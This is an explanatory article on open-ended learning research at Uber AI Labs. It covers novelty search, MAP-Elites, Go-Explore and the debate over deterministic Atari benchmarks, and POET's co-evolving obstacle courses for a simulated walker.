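# Open-ended learning at Uber AI Labs: Go-Explore, POET and AI-generating algorithms

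## Uber AI Labs and the idea of open-ended search

Open-ended learning aims to build algorithms that keep producing new and more complex results instead of stopping once they have solved a single problem. Between 2018 and 2020, a small group at Uber AI Labs, the research arm of the ride-hailing company Uber, did some of the best-known work in the area. The group built Go-Explore, which plays difficult video games by returning to places it has already reached and exploring from there; POET, which generates obstacle courses while it learns to cross them; and Generative Teaching Networks, which produce training data for other networks. Jeff Clune, a member of the group, argued in 2019 that general AI might come sooner from an algorithm that learns to build it than from engineers assembling it by hand.

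Uber set up the laboratory on 5 December 2016 by buying Geometric Intelligence, a two-year-old start-up with 15 employees, for an undisclosed sum. According to Marinova (2016), in *Uber Just Bought a Startup You’ve Never Heard Of*, the start-up had reportedly never published research or offered a product, so Uber was in effect paying for the people. Gary Marcus, the New York University professor who ran the start-up, became the laboratory's director but gave up the post in March 2017. Kenneth Stanley had co-founded Geometric Intelligence, Clune had joined in 2015, and Joel Lehman, who wrote his doctorate under Stanley, was its first employee, according to Stochastic Labs' *Joel Lehman*. Clune told Vorwerck (2019), in *Advancing AI*, that he and Stanley each led a team at Uber, that the two teams worked together daily, and that Lehman collaborated on all of the work.

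Uber announced the closure of AI Labs on 18 May 2020, in the first spring of the pandemic. Abril (2020) reported in *Uber's new plan* that the company's rides business had fallen 80% in April, and that it announced 3,000 layoffs along with the closure, on top of 3,700 earlier that month. Clune had already left for OpenAI. Stanley followed in June to lead a team on open-endedness there, according to Yuan of the news site Synced, and Lehman joined as co-lead. All three have since left OpenAI. Stanley is now senior vice president of open-endedness at Lila Sciences, a company that runs automated laboratories, and Lehman works on his team. Clune is a professor at the University of British Columbia and, since January 2026, a co-founder of Recursive, a start-up that aims to build self-improving AI. The Star's *Notable researchers join US$4bil effort to build self-improving AI* (2026) reported that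 Recursive was valued at more than four billion dollars and had fewer than 30 employees.

### How a reward can mislead

Most of the group's work concerned reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. The *environment* is the simulated world or task in which an agent acts, such as a video game or a strip of ground that a two-legged robot has to cross. The agent's *policy* is the rule it uses to choose actions, here usually a neural network that takes in what the agent senses and outputs a movement. The *reward* is a number that scores how the agent is doing, and training adjusts the network's weights to increase the total reward. The agent learns only from this score, and nobody tells it what the right action would have been.

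One training method that the group used, evolution strategies, makes it easy to see how much hangs on that score. Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019), in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, write the policy's weights as θ. The method makes *n* copies of them, adds a small random change σε to each copy, lets each altered policy run through the task once, and records the reward *E* that it earns. The weights then move in the direction

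$$\frac{E_1\epsilon_1+E_2\epsilon_2+\dots+E_n\epsilon_n}{n\sigma}$$

where *E*<sub>1</sub> is the reward that the first copy earned, ε<sub>1</sub> is the random change made to it, and so on for the rest. The random changes which earned more reward therefore pull harder.

A reward is *sparse* when it changes so rarely that random behaviour almost never earns anything. Every *E* in the sum is then zero, so the weights don't change and the method learns nothing. A *deceptive* reward steers the method in the wrong direction, because raising the score in the short term leads away from the best solution.

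Wang and colleagues give an example of a search stuck in this way. Their simulated walker earns reward for moving forward and loses 100 points if it falls, which also ends the run. They trained it from scratch on a course with wide gaps. It learned to walk to the first gap, lower one foot slowly to the bottom, and balance there until time ran out. Other policies did cross the gap, but a policy that is only beginning to jump mostly falls and loses the 100 points, while standing still loses almost nothing. The walker had reached a *local optimum*, a point from which small changes lower the score even though a much better solution exists further away.

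### Stepping stones and novelty search

The group's projects share an idea that predates the lab. According to this idea, reaching an ambitious goal depends on intermediate results, or *stepping stones*, that often look nothing like the goal. *Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) illustrates this with a finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when a person tries to pull their fingers out. To escape, the person must first push their fingers further in, which seems to make matters worse and would lower a score based on how far apart the fingers are.

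Researchers had long dealt with this by hand, setting the learner a series of tasks of increasing difficulty. That works if someone already knows what the stepping stones are, but for a hard enough goal nobody does. *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives*, a chapter from the same period, argues that the slope of the score also becomes a poorer guide for the search as the objective becomes more ambitious.

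Stanley came to the view partly through an accident. In 2007 he and his students built Picbreeder, a website on which users "breed" pictures by clicking on one they like to get a set of mutated descendants. Lila Sciences' *What's a Science Startup Doing with an Open-Endedness Team?* (2026) describes how he clicked on what looked like an alien face, which became a racing car several generations later. Someone who had set out to breed a car would have had no reason to keep the face. This is only an anecdote, but experimental evidence for the view came from an algorithm that Lehman and Stanley first described in 2008.

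Novelty search is an evolutionary algorithm, meaning that it keeps a population of candidate solutions, makes randomly altered copies, and breeds from the ones that score best. What is odd about it is the score. It ignores the goal entirely and rewards a candidate for behaving differently from those that came before. The researcher first decides how to describe a behaviour. The algorithm then compares each new candidate *x* with the current population and with an archive of past candidates that were novel in their day, finds the *k* most similar, and takes the average distance to them:

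$$\rho(x)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\mathrm{dist}(x,\mu_i)$$

Here μ<sub>i</sub> is the *i*-th nearest neighbour. A large ρ means that few others have done anything similar, and a candidate whose ρ exceeds a set threshold joins the archive. With a two-legged robot, for example, the first few ways of falling over are new and earn a reward, but falling soon stops being new. Eventually the robot can only do something different by staying up for a while, so the search can produce walking even though walking was never set as a goal.

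Lehman and Stanley tested the method on a simulated robot in two mazes, with dead ends that lead close to the goal. They evolved the robot's network with NEAT, a method of Stanley's that starts from small networks and adds parts over time. One version rewarded robots for finishing near the goal, and the other for finishing somewhere new. In the easier maze both versions always succeeded, but the goal-seeking one needed about three times as many trials (56,334 against 18,274 on average). In the harder maze novelty search succeeded in 39 of 40 runs and the goal-seeking search in 3. A control that selected robots at random succeeded in 4, so rewarding closeness to the goal worked no better there than random selection.

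Those numbers are striking, but Lehman and Stanley designed the mazes to be deceptive. They argue that a search for novelty need not wander forever, because the task limits how many different behaviours are possible. Many different networks drive the robot into the same corner, and all of them count as one behaviour. They tested this argument by removing two of the outer walls, so that the robot could roam over empty ground outside and always end up somewhere new. Novelty search solved that version in 5 of 100 runs and goal-seeking search in 2. Goal-seeking search was still no better, but the result shows how much novelty search had relied on the walls to limit where the robot could go.

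The description of behaviour also matters. Recording the robot's position 200 times during a run, instead of once at the end, made no significant difference to the results. Recording only its distance from the goal cut the successes to 11 of 40, because robots at opposite ends of the maze then looked alike and the search could no longer distinguish the useful ones. Novelty search therefore still needs someone who understands the task to choose which differences count.

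### Quality diversity and goal switching

Pure novelty search ignores performance. If it finds a robot that walks oddly, it looks for another new behaviour instead of improving the walk. *Quality diversity algorithms* do consider performance, but they compare each solution only with others of its kind and keep the best found of each. One of Stanley's colleagues at Lila Sciences explains the difference with restaurants. An ordinary optimiser looks for the best-reviewed restaurant in San Francisco, while a quality diversity algorithm looks for the best one at each price in each neighbourhood.

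MAP-Elites, which Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Clune introduced in 2015, does this about as simply as possible. The researcher picks a few features of behaviour, such as a robot's speed and how often each foot touches the ground, and divides the possible values into a grid. Each cell holds at most one solution. The algorithm picks a filled cell at random, makes a slightly altered copy of its solution, tests the copy, and works out from its behaviour which cell it belongs in. The copy goes into that cell if the cell is empty or if the copy is better than the solution already there.

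The altered copy often lands in a different cell from its parent, which is a large part of why such methods work. A solution that developed as one kind can become the best of another kind. The Uber group calls this *goal switching*, or transfer, which means testing a solution developed for one problem on another and adopting it there if it does better.

Clune had studied goal switching with Anh Nguyen and Jason Yosinski before he came to Uber. Their Innovation Engine evolved pictures and used an image-recognition network to score them. For each class of object the network could recognise, the algorithm kept the picture that the network assigned to that class with the most confidence. It then altered one of these pictures and tested the result in every class, not only its parent's. Wang and colleagues, summarising the work, report that the line of descent to a good picture often ran through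 seemingly unrelated classes, and that the search needed these detours to do well in some classes.

A network's confidence is an unreliable measure of a picture. *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, which the same three researchers published that year (listed in *Jeff Clune CV*), is about pictures that mean nothing to a person but that a network labels with high confidence. This weakens any claim about the art. It doesn't affect the finding about detours, which concerns how the search reached high scores, even if those scores were a poor measure of the pictures.

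Joost Huizinga and Clune later applied the same principle to tasks with several parts. Their algorithm kept the best solution it found for each combination of subtasks, and it solved a robot problem with six subtasks and a maze problem with a hundred.

### Mazes that evolve along with their solvers

In all of these methods, the environment is fixed. The robot may eventually find every interesting way of moving through its maze, and then there is nothing left to find. Brant and Stanley (2017), in *Minimal Criterion Coevolution*, let the mazes evolve too.

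Brant and Stanley's algorithm keeps two populations, one of mazes and one of neural networks that steer through them. Neither has a score to maximise. Members only have to meet a minimal criterion to reproduce. A network must solve at least one maze, and a maze must be solved by at least one network. The idea comes from nature, where an organism need only survive long enough to have offspring. These criteria keep the mazes from becoming impossible and the networks from becoming useless. In a single run the mazes grew more complex and more varied, and networks that could solve them kept appearing. The algorithm needed no archive and no description of behaviour, the step on which novelty search depends most.

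Wang and colleagues, who built on this work for POET, point out two weaknesses. Once a network has solved its maze, it has no incentive to solve it better, so the population fills up with barely adequate solutions. And a new maze survives only if some network can already solve it, so the algorithm deletes a maze that is slightly too hard for every current network, even if one of them could master it after a little training. Harder mazes therefore arise only by drift, when a mutation happens to add complexity that an existing network can handle. Training the networks on their mazes, instead of only checking whether they can solve them, would address both weaknesses.

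### Why evolution is the model

*Open-ended search* is meant to keep producing new and more complex results, with no fixed final target. In the Lila Sciences profile, Stanley adds that the discoveries should stay interesting, and ideally become more so the longer the search runs. Much depends on what counts as interesting, and the field has never agreed on a definition. In 2011, Lehman and Stanley accepted the continual production of novel forms as enough, while acknowledging that other researchers asked for a continual supply of new *adaptations*, which is a stricter test.

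Biological evolution is the standard example because it is the one process everyone accepts as open-ended. It has run for more than a billion years without converging on a single best organism. It also creates the problems it solves, having produced both trees with leaves high off the ground and giraffes that can reach them. Wang and colleagues add the argument that matters most to AI researchers, which is that evolution is the only process that has produced human-level intelligence, and it did so without being directed toward it.

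Attempts to copy this in software had mostly disappointed. In Tierra, a simulated world of the early 1990s, self-copying programs competed for space on a virtual computer. Parasites appeared among them, followed by programs immune to the parasites, but then new forms stopped appearing, as they did in similar worlds. In *Open-endedness*, an essay published by O'Reilly, Stanley, Lehman and Soros (2017) thought the problem deserved to rank with AI itself as a grand challenge. They observed that most evolutionary algorithms run for perhaps a couple of days before they converge or get stuck, and that even the ones built for creativity soon run out of new things to find in their search space.

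It is less clear how far the comparison with nature can guide an engineering programme. Some biologists hold that complexity in evolution arises mainly as a by-product of random change and that strong selection hinders it. Lehman and Stanley rely on this view but concede that it is controversial. Evolution also had what Clune described to Vorwerck as a "planet-sized computer", which alone may explain part of its success. An experiment can show whether a search that collects stepping stones reaches results that a direct search does not, but no experiment of finite length can show that the search would have gone on for ever.

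The three Uber projects test that idea in different settings. Go-Explore searches one fixed environment, such as a single Atari game, and keeps an archive of the different situations it has reached so that it can return to any of them and explore from there. POET also changes the environment, so that new obstacle courses and the policies for crossing them develop together. Generative Teaching Networks generate the training data from which another network learns.

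## Go-Explore and the dispute over determinism

Reinforcement learning programs still did poorly at two 1980s Atari games, Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall, long after they had learned to play most of the others well. In Montezuma's Revenge, an explorer has to climb ladders, jump over skulls and collect keys, and most of these actions bring no reward until much later. Ordinary algorithms usually fail to get out of the first room. Pitfall has 32 treasures scattered over 255 rooms and deducts points for hitting obstacles, so its rewards are sparse and deceptive, and most agents learn to stand still.

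On 26 November 2018 the Uber group announced that it had solved Montezuma's Revenge and set a record on Pitfall (Lehman, Clune and Stanley, 2018, *Montezuma’s Revenge Solved by Go-Explore, a New Algorithm for Hard-Exploration Problems*). The announcement started an argument about whether the group had tested its algorithm under the same conditions as other researchers.

### Detachment and derailment

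The usual remedy for sparse rewards at the time was *intrinsic motivation*, which gives the agent a bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations. The bonus for a place shrinks as the agent revisits it. Lehman and colleagues suspected that this makes an algorithm fail to return to places it has only partly explored, a problem they called *detachment*.

They imagine an agent standing between the entrances to two mazes. It happens to start in the west maze, and the bonus draws it about halfway through. Then it wanders by chance into the east maze, finds plenty of bonus, and explores that maze to the end. The far half of the west maze is still unexplored, but the agent has used up the bonus along the route to it, so nothing draws it back. Its network has probably also forgotten how to get there, since neural networks tend to lose old skills as they learn new ones.

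*Derailment* is the failure to get back to a promising place when the algorithm tries to return there. Most algorithms explore by mixing random actions into everything the agent does, including the trip back. If a ledge is 100 exact actions away and the agent acts at random 5% of the time, its chance of getting there without a random action is 0.95<sup>100</sup>, or about 0.6%. With less randomness it would arrive more often, but it would then hardly explore once it got there. *First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2021), the full account of the project published in *Nature*, treats detachment and derailment as the main obstacles to exploration.

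### How the search works

Go-Explore keeps an archive of situations it has reached, along with the best route found to each. It then repeats four steps:

1. Pick a situation from the archive at random, with a preference for promising ones.
2. Go back to it without exploring on the way.
3. Explore from there.
4. Add any new situations to the archive, and replace the stored route to an old one if the new route scores higher or is shorter.

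The archive prevents detachment, and returning without exploring prevents derailment.

To return to an earlier point in the game, the Atari version simply loads a save. Replaying the stored actions from the start would also work in a deterministic environment, but loading the save solved the first level 45 times faster. The exploration is just as simple. The agent takes 100 random actions, with a 95% chance at each step of repeating the previous one, so that it keeps moving in one direction for a while. This stage uses no neural network.

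Most of the design work went into deciding which situations count as the same. A game has too many distinct screens to store, so Go-Explore groups similar ones into a *cell* and keeps one entry per cell. In the simplest version, each screen is shrunk to 11 by 8 pixels with 8 levels of grey, and screens that then look identical share a cell. This works in Montezuma's Revenge because little on the screen moves apart from the explorer, so the shrunken image roughly shows where he is.

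The right amount of shrinking differs between games. If every screen gets its own cell, the archive becomes unmanageable, and if all of them fall into one cell, the search has nowhere to return to. By 2021 Go-Explore was adjusting the width, height and number of grey levels as it ran. It tried candidate settings on a sample of recent screens and kept the one with the highest value of

$$O=\frac{H}{L},\qquad H=-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{p_i\log p_i}{\log n},\qquad L=\sqrt{\left|\frac{n}{T}-1\right|+1}$$

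Here *n* is the number of cells that the setting produces, *T* is the target number, and *p*<sub>i</sub> is the share of screens that fall into cell *i*. *H* is at its maximum of 1 when the screens are spread evenly over the cells, and *L* is at its minimum of 1 when *n* equals *T*.

Alternatively, a researcher can choose the features that define a cell. For Montezuma's Revenge, the group used the explorer's position, the room, the level and the keys he held, all of which a short program read from the screen. The group calls this the version with domain knowledge. Only the archive uses these features, and the network trained afterwards plays from the screen alone.

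Go-Explore clearly draws on MAP-Elites, but its cells represent places in the game rather than styles of behaviour. It also continues from where an earlier attempt stopped, whereas MAP-Elites runs an altered policy from the start.

### Robustification

The search produces a list of actions, which can fail if anything in the game changes. The second phase, *robustification*, trains a neural network that can cope with such changes. The group used the "backward algorithm", which Tim Salimans and Richard Chen had developed at OpenAI to learn from a recording of a human player. In Go-Explore, the recordings come from the search.

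The agent starts near the end of the recording and practises until it does at least as well from there as the recorded player. Then its starting point moves back a little. OpenAI's *Learning Montezuma’s Revenge from a single demonstration* gives the example of reaching the first key in the game. Once the agent can climb the ladder to the key, it starts from the point where it has to jump over a skull, then from the rope before that, and so on back to the beginning.

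The agent learns by ordinary reinforcement learning from well-chosen starting points instead of copying the recorded actions, so it can improve on the recording. In one case on Pitfall, a network trained from a recording that scored 22,505 points reached 64,616.

### The scores of November 2018

Before Go-Explore, the best average score on Montezuma's Revenge was 11,347. When Go-Explore used shrunken screens as cells, its search found 37 rooms on average and finished the first level in 65% of runs. The networks trained on the successful runs averaged 35,410 points, slightly more than the human expert average of 34,900. With domain knowledge, the search found 238 rooms and the networks averaged 469,209 points. Some scored more than two million, while the human world record was 1,219,200. Levels after the third are nearly identical, so a network that could finish three could usually continue.

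On Pitfall the networks scored over 21,000. Lehman and colleagues knew of no earlier algorithm that had scored above zero without human demonstrations, but readers later pointed them to two that had, both apparently in a fully deterministic version of the game. The networks' score depended entirely on domain knowledge. When the search used shrunken screens instead, it found 22 rooms but no treasure, probably because many rooms of Pitfall look the same.

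### Memorised moves and sticky actions

Researchers run these games on the Arcade Learning Environment, which is deterministic, so the same actions from the start always lead to the same result. In *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) had shown why this is a problem for a benchmark. They tested the Brute, an algorithm that records every sequence of actions it tries and follows the best one so far, occasionally deviating at random. Although it learns nothing general about a game, it averaged 1,432 on Space Invaders and 6,909 on Asterix, about twice the scores of DQN, the best-known neural network method (673 and 3,501). It did worse than DQN on the other three games tested.

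Their remedy was *sticky actions*. At each step the game may ignore the agent's choice *a* and repeat the action it carried out before:

$$A_t=\begin{cases}a & \text{with probability } 1-\varsigma\\ A_{t-1} & \text{with probability } \varsigma\end{cases}$$

They set ς to 0.25. A repeated action can disrupt a memorised sequence only when the sequence was due to change action. If a sequence contains 20 changes that must all be timed exactly, it works with probability 0.75<sup>20</sup>, or about 0.3%. Some delays are harmless in real games, but a long route through Montezuma's Revenge also needs many more than 20 changes. An agent that watches the screen can notice that it is late and correct itself. With sticky actions, the Brute's scores fell to 148 on Space Invaders and 308 on Asterix, while DQN scored 687 and 3,123, much as before.

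In November, the Uber group had used an older convention instead of sticky actions, in which the agent does nothing for a random number of steps, up to 30, before play begins. Machado and colleagues had already rejected that convention because the game stays deterministic once play starts, and methods like the Brute still do well. They wanted sticky actions during both training and evaluation, and proposed scoring agents on their play *while* they learn. Go-Explore fits that standard very poorly because it searches first and produces a policy only at the end.

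Julian Togelius, who works on AI for games, complained in The Register's *Montezuma's Revenge can finally be laid to rest* that Go-Explore "throws the whole RL problem overboard and decides to simply search instead", exploiting a game that is deterministic and that the program can reset. He thought the method might suit warehouse robots if the layout never changed. Rupam Mahmood of the robotics start-up Kindred AI told The Register that many simulators rest on assumptions, such as determinism, that fail in the real world, and that this had made learning on physical robots difficult.

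Alex Irpan, who worked on machine learning and robotics at Google, published a critical blog post within two days. According to MIT Technology Review's *Uber has cracked two classic ’80s video games* (2018), he asked why the group had put out a press release without a technical paper, and argued that changing the state of the game may have changed the playing field. The group had suggested solving robot tasks in simulation and then transferring the result to real machines, but Irpan was "fairly pessimistic" about this. Emma Brunskill of Stanford, whose group had made more modest progress on Pitfall with a similar approach, called the results "very impressive".

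### The reply

On 3 December Lehman and colleagues added a long note to their announcement. They accepted that a finished policy has to cope with randomness, and that sticky actions test this better than idle steps at the start, but they disputed that the training must be random too. Most reinforcement learning happens in simulators, and almost any simulator can be made deterministic. They argued that if a robot reliably finds survivors after a disaster, it shouldn't matter that an early stage of its training was deterministic. Where no simulator exists, the learning algorithm has to deal with randomness from the start. They proposed separate benchmarks for the two cases.

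They also tested the existing networks with sticky actions, which the networks had not been trained on. The average score on Montezuma's Revenge dropped from 35,410 to 19,540 without domain knowledge and from 469,209 to 72,543 with it. (The note gives these two results in reverse order, evidently by mistake.) Nine days later the group had robustified new networks with sticky actions, and these averaged 33,836 without domain knowledge and 281,264 with it. So the finished policies weren't memorised sequences of actions, although they had learned from such sequences.

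The group conceded that it had not tried the version of Montezuma's Revenge in which training is random as well, and that Random Network Distillation still held the record there. In this intrinsic-motivation method from OpenAI, one network learns to predict the output of another that has fixed, random weights. It predicts badly on screens it has seldom seen, so its error serves as the novelty bonus.

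The distinction between training and testing is sound, but it weakens the headline comparison. The algorithm that scored 11,347 points had explored without saving and loading the game, so the gap between the scores reflects both Go-Explore's idea and its use of a resettable simulator. The simulator alone was not enough, since earlier planning programs with the same access had done far worse than Go-Explore on Montezuma's Revenge. A general one scored 540 in 2015, and one with hand-written rules for the game reached 14,900 the year after.

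Not everyone accepted the proposal for two benchmarks. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde, 2019) cited the debate in setting out a stricter testing standard. It required sticky actions in both training and testing because realistic tasks don't let an agent practice in a deterministic environment.

### The *Nature* paper

After the announcement, Ecoffet and colleagues ran the version with shrunken screens on eleven games known to be hard to explore or on which algorithms still scored below people. The search was deterministic, but robustification and testing used sticky actions. Go-Explore beat the average human score in all eleven games, and beat the best earlier algorithm in all but Freeway, where both reached the maximum score. It averaged 43,791 on Montezuma's Revenge. On Pitfall it now scored 6,954 without domain knowledge, just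 above the human score of 6,463.

The average human is a low standard, though. Toromanoff and colleagues found that the median world record was about 44 times as far above random play as the beginner-level scores that most Atari papers use. On Montezuma's Revenge, Go-Explore beat the human record only with domain knowledge, averaging 1,731,645 points.

The paper answers the main objection with *policy-based Go-Explore*, which never loads a saved game. Instead, it trains a network to reach a given cell. Distant cells are hard to reach in one go, so the network follows the chain of cells along the best known route. It also trains on its own rare successes, which helps it retain a trick that random actions found only once. After arriving, the agent either acts at random or gives the network a new goal, such as a neighbouring cell. Exploring with the network eventually discovered more than four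 times as many new cells as random actions did.

The table gives average scores for each version. The 2018 rows come from Lehman and colleagues and the 2021 rows from Ecoffet and colleagues.

| Version | Montezuma's Revenge, shrunken screens | Montezuma's Revenge, domain knowledge | Pitfall, domain knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2018, idle steps at start | 35,410 | 469,209 | over 21,000 |
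| Same networks, tested with sticky actions | 19,540 | 72,543 | 4,655 |
| December 2018, robustified with sticky actions | 33,836 | 281,264 | 20,527 |
| 2021, deterministic search, robustified with sticky actions | 43,791 | 1,731,645 | 102,571 |
| 2021, policy-based, randomness throughout | not reported | 97,728 | 20,093 |

The last row shows that Go-Explore can work without a deterministic simulator, though its score on Montezuma's Revenge then falls to about one-eighteenth of the score in the row above. That still beat the best earlier result, 11,618, but Ecoffet and colleagues tested this version on only two games and only with domain knowledge, which its rivals didn't have. They therefore answered the 2018 criticism in principle, but on fairly narrow evidence.

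By this time the group had also accepted its critics' objection to deterministic testing. DeepMind's Agent57 had passed the human baseline on all the Atari games at about the same time, but Ecoffet and colleagues discounted that result because Agent57 was tested under mostly deterministic conditions.

Irpan's doubt about robots is harder to settle. The paper includes a simulated robot arm that has to pick up an object and put it on one of four shelves, two of them behind latched doors. The arm earns a reward only when the object is on the right shelf. PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, found no rewards in a billion frames of training. An intrinsic-motivation method with the same cells as Go-Explore also found none, and never learned to grasp reliably even though it got a bonus for touching the object. Go-Explore's final policies succeeded in 99% of trials. That is a strong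 result for exploration, but the cells came from the simulator's internal data, such as the position of the gripper and of the door latches, and the experiment didn't use a physical robot. It was still unclear, as it had been in 2018, whether such a policy would work on a real arm.

### Descendants, with and without language models

Later work has mostly focused on the hand-designed parts of Go-Explore. In *Cell-Free Latent Go-Explore*, Gallouédec and Dellandréa point out that the method can fail completely if the cells are uninformative, and they replace the cells with a representation that the algorithm learns.

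*Intelligent Go-Explore* uses a foundation model, a large model trained on broad data, to decide which situations to save, which to return to and what to try next. The original Go-Explore used hand-made rules for these decisions. The change is appealing because a foundation model can already judge, to some extent, what looks promising. *Dual-Scale World Models for LLM Agents Towards Hard-Exploration Problems* (2025) objects that *Intelligent Go-Explore* doesn't define "promising". Its agent, GLoW, chooses a saved state by judging each one against a summary of what all earlier attempts found. It then makes several attempts from that state and revises a second, local summary after each.

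On the Atari games, the method in *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (Mhammedi and Cohan, 2026) far outperforms the version of Go-Explore without domain knowledge. The method, GowU, is a similar kind of search but has no archive of cells. It runs groups of game copies side by side, each taking random actions for a few steps at a time. When a copy loses a life, it restarts from the position of the surviving copy with the most points. Points are rare, so most comparisons end in a tie, and the copy with the least familiar screen is then chosen. GowU measures familiarity with the prediction error from Random Network Distillation, which was a rival to Go-Explore in 2018. When Mhammedi and Cohan removed this signal, exploration failed.

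After robustification with the backward algorithm, GowU averaged 196,312 on Montezuma's Revenge, 101,972 on Pitfall and 6,436 on Venture, a third hard game. Go-Explore without domain knowledge scored 43,791, about 7,000 and 2,281 on the same games. With domain knowledge, Go-Explore still scores far higher than GowU on Montezuma's Revenge and about the same on Pitfall. The strongest intrinsic-motivation method in the comparison reached roughly 14,500 on Montezuma's Revenge and 16,200 on Pitfall. GowU gets a little help during the search, which treats losing a life as failure and runs Pitfall with the timer off.

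In the 2018 argument, Togelius objected that the game was both deterministic and resettable. GowU also separates these two assumptions. It searches with sticky actions on, so its environment is random throughout, but it still loads saved games. Loading a save doesn't require replaying any actions, so randomness interferes with it little. The most important assumption is therefore the ability to reset, which a physical robot lacks.

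A language model can be returned to an earlier state, because its environment is the text written so far and going back means cutting that text off at an earlier word. *First Return, Entropy-Eliciting Explore* (2025) uses this to train models to reason. The method generates a promising solution, finds the points where the model's prediction of the next word was least certain, and starts new attempts from there. Comparing their results gives the model feedback on individual steps of its reasoning, which is less sparse than a single reward for the final answer.

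## POET and Generative Teaching Networks: algorithms that make their own training problems

The Uber group published POET, the Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer, in 2019. Unlike Go-Explore, which searches a game that people designed, POET also makes the tasks. It keeps a list of obstacle courses, each paired with its own neural network.

### POET's loop

The agent is the two-legged walker that got stuck at the gap. It moves through a two-dimensional world viewed from the side. Its network takes in 24 numbers, ten of them from range finders that sense the ground ahead, and controls the hips and knees. Besides the penalty for falling, the walker loses a few points for tilting and for effort. Wang and colleagues count a course as solved when the walker reaches the far end with at least 230 points, which requires a reasonably efficient gait.

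POET starts with one flat course and a walker controlled by a network with random weights. Every so often it makes new courses by altering old ones. A course can serve as a parent once its walker scores at least 200 on it, which usually means the walker reaches the end. POET picks parents at random and changes some of their settings by a fixed step, such as 0.4 units of gap width, until it has 512 children. Each child comes with a copy of its parent's walker.

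POET then tries out the copied walker and discards any course on which it scores below 50 or above 300, because such courses are probably too hard or too easy to learn from. It ranks the remaining courses by novelty, using the formula from novelty search but measuring distances between course settings instead of behaviours. Going down the ranking, it checks whether a walker from another course does better on the new one, applies the 50-to-300 test again, and admits courses up to a set number. (Wang and colleagues rank by novelty in their pseudocode, but a passage in their main text puts the lowest-scoring courses first.) When the list is full, the oldest courses drop out.

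Since success takes 230 points, a course can enter the list before any walker can solve it. POET keeps such a course, which minimal criterion coevolution would have deleted, and trains a walker on it using evolution strategies. Each training step is θ<sub>t+1</sub> = θ<sub>t</sub> + α*g*<sub>t</sub>, where *g*<sub>t</sub> is the direction given by the evolution strategies formula and the learning rate α sets how far the weights move. POET uses 512 altered copies per step. In practice, it replaces the raw rewards with their ranks so that a few extreme scores don't dominate the sum.

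The last part of the loop is transfer. At regular intervals, POET tries every walker on every other course, both as it is and after a single training step there. If the best of these candidates beats the course's current walker, a copy of it replaces the current one.

One run shows why this helps. The first walker learned to cross flat ground in a crouch, almost on its knees, which worked well enough that small changes to the gait didn't improve it. At iteration 400 POET created a child course with small stumps, and the walker copied to it kept tripping over them. After several hundred more iterations it had learned to stand up and jump over them. At iteration 1,175 POET tried this walker on the original flat course, where it beat the crouching one and replaced it. With further training there it reached 349 points. Wang and colleagues also trained the crouching walker for 3,000 iterations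 with transfer switched off, and it was still crouching at the end, with 309 points.

### Tests against simpler training

POET's hardest courses are only interesting if ordinary training can't solve them, so Wang and colleagues trained new walkers from scratch on three that POET had created and solved. They used the same evolution strategies as POET, with five runs per course of up to 16,000 steps each. The best scores were 17.9 on the course with wide gaps, 39.6 on the one with rugged ground and 13.6 on the one with high stumps. The walkers moved forward a little and then stopped in front of an obstacle, like the one that balanced with a foot in the gap.

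A fairer comparison is with a curriculum, in which a walker starts on flat ground and moves through harder and harder courses toward the target. In Wang and colleagues' version, whenever the walker scored 200, each obstacle setting either stayed the same or rose by one step. They sorted the target courses by how many of three thresholds they passed, which were 2 times the gap width, 1.2 times the stump height and 4.5 times the roughness in the standard hard version of the task. Walkers trained with the curriculum often solved courses that passed one threshold ("challenging"), but failed on those that passed two ("very challenging") or all three ("extremely challenging").

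This comparison favours POET in two ways. Each curriculum run got as many training steps as POET had spent on the target and its line of ancestors, but this excludes POET's training on the other courses in its list, which provided more walkers to transfer. The researchers also chose the targets from courses POET had already solved, so POET could not fail. They concede that it can't guarantee reaching a target set in advance. The experiment therefore shows that POET solves courses this particular curriculum doesn't, but not that it would be the better way to solve a course chosen in advance.

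The evidence on transfer is clearer. Each of the three main runs made nearly 19,000 attempts to replace a walker, and about half succeeded. Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2020) judged in *Enhanced POET* that many of these replacements were false positives, because scores are noisy and a candidate had to win only once. When they required a candidate to beat the best of the current walker's last five scores, both before and after the extra training step, the success rate fell to 22%. POET still reached courses as hard and as varied as before, with about 80% of the computation. The stronger evidence for transfer is that three runs of the original POET without transfers solved no "extremely challenging" courses.

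The main runs each took about ten days on 256 processor cores, with 20 courses on the list at a time. Five kinds of setting describe a course (stump height, gap width, step height, number of steps and roughness), and each has a maximum, so POET eventually runs out of harder courses to make. The walker's body never changes, although the survey *Embodied Co-Design for Rapidly Evolving Agents* (2025) covers a later extension in which body, controller and course evolve together. A run produces a collection of specialists. Each course keeps the random seed that fixed its layout, so its walker always practises on the same ground, and POET doesn't reward a walker for coping with all the courses.

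### Enhanced POET

The 2020 version replaced the list of obstacle settings with a small neural network that takes a horizontal position as input and outputs the height of the ground there. Mutation changes the network's weights or adds nodes and connections, using the NEAT method mentioned earlier, so the terrain can start as a plain slope and become as complex as the network allows.

POET had measured novelty by comparing courses' gap widths and stump heights, but networks of different shapes have no common list of numbers to compare. Wang and colleagues instead compared courses by how the walkers rank on them. POET runs every current and archived walker on a course, clips very high and very low scores, and ranks the walkers by score. The distance between two courses is the distance between their lists of ranks. For example, a walker that holds one leg in the air wastes energy and comes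 last on flat ground, but it may come first among high stumps. A course that reverses the order in this way probably requires a different skill, whatever it looks like. On the old obstacle courses, the new measure took about 82% more computation than the hand-made one to get equally varied results, but it needs no knowledge of the domain.

The group also measured whether a run was still producing anything new by counting the courses that were neither too easy nor too hard for all the walkers the run had produced so far, and that the run later solved. For the original POET, this count levelled off after about 20,000 iterations. For Enhanced POET, it was still climbing when the runs ended at 60,000, though a little more slowly after 30,000. Wang and colleagues attribute the slowdown to harder courses needing more training. They expect the count to flatten eventually, because a walker of this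 kind can cross only so many kinds of ground.

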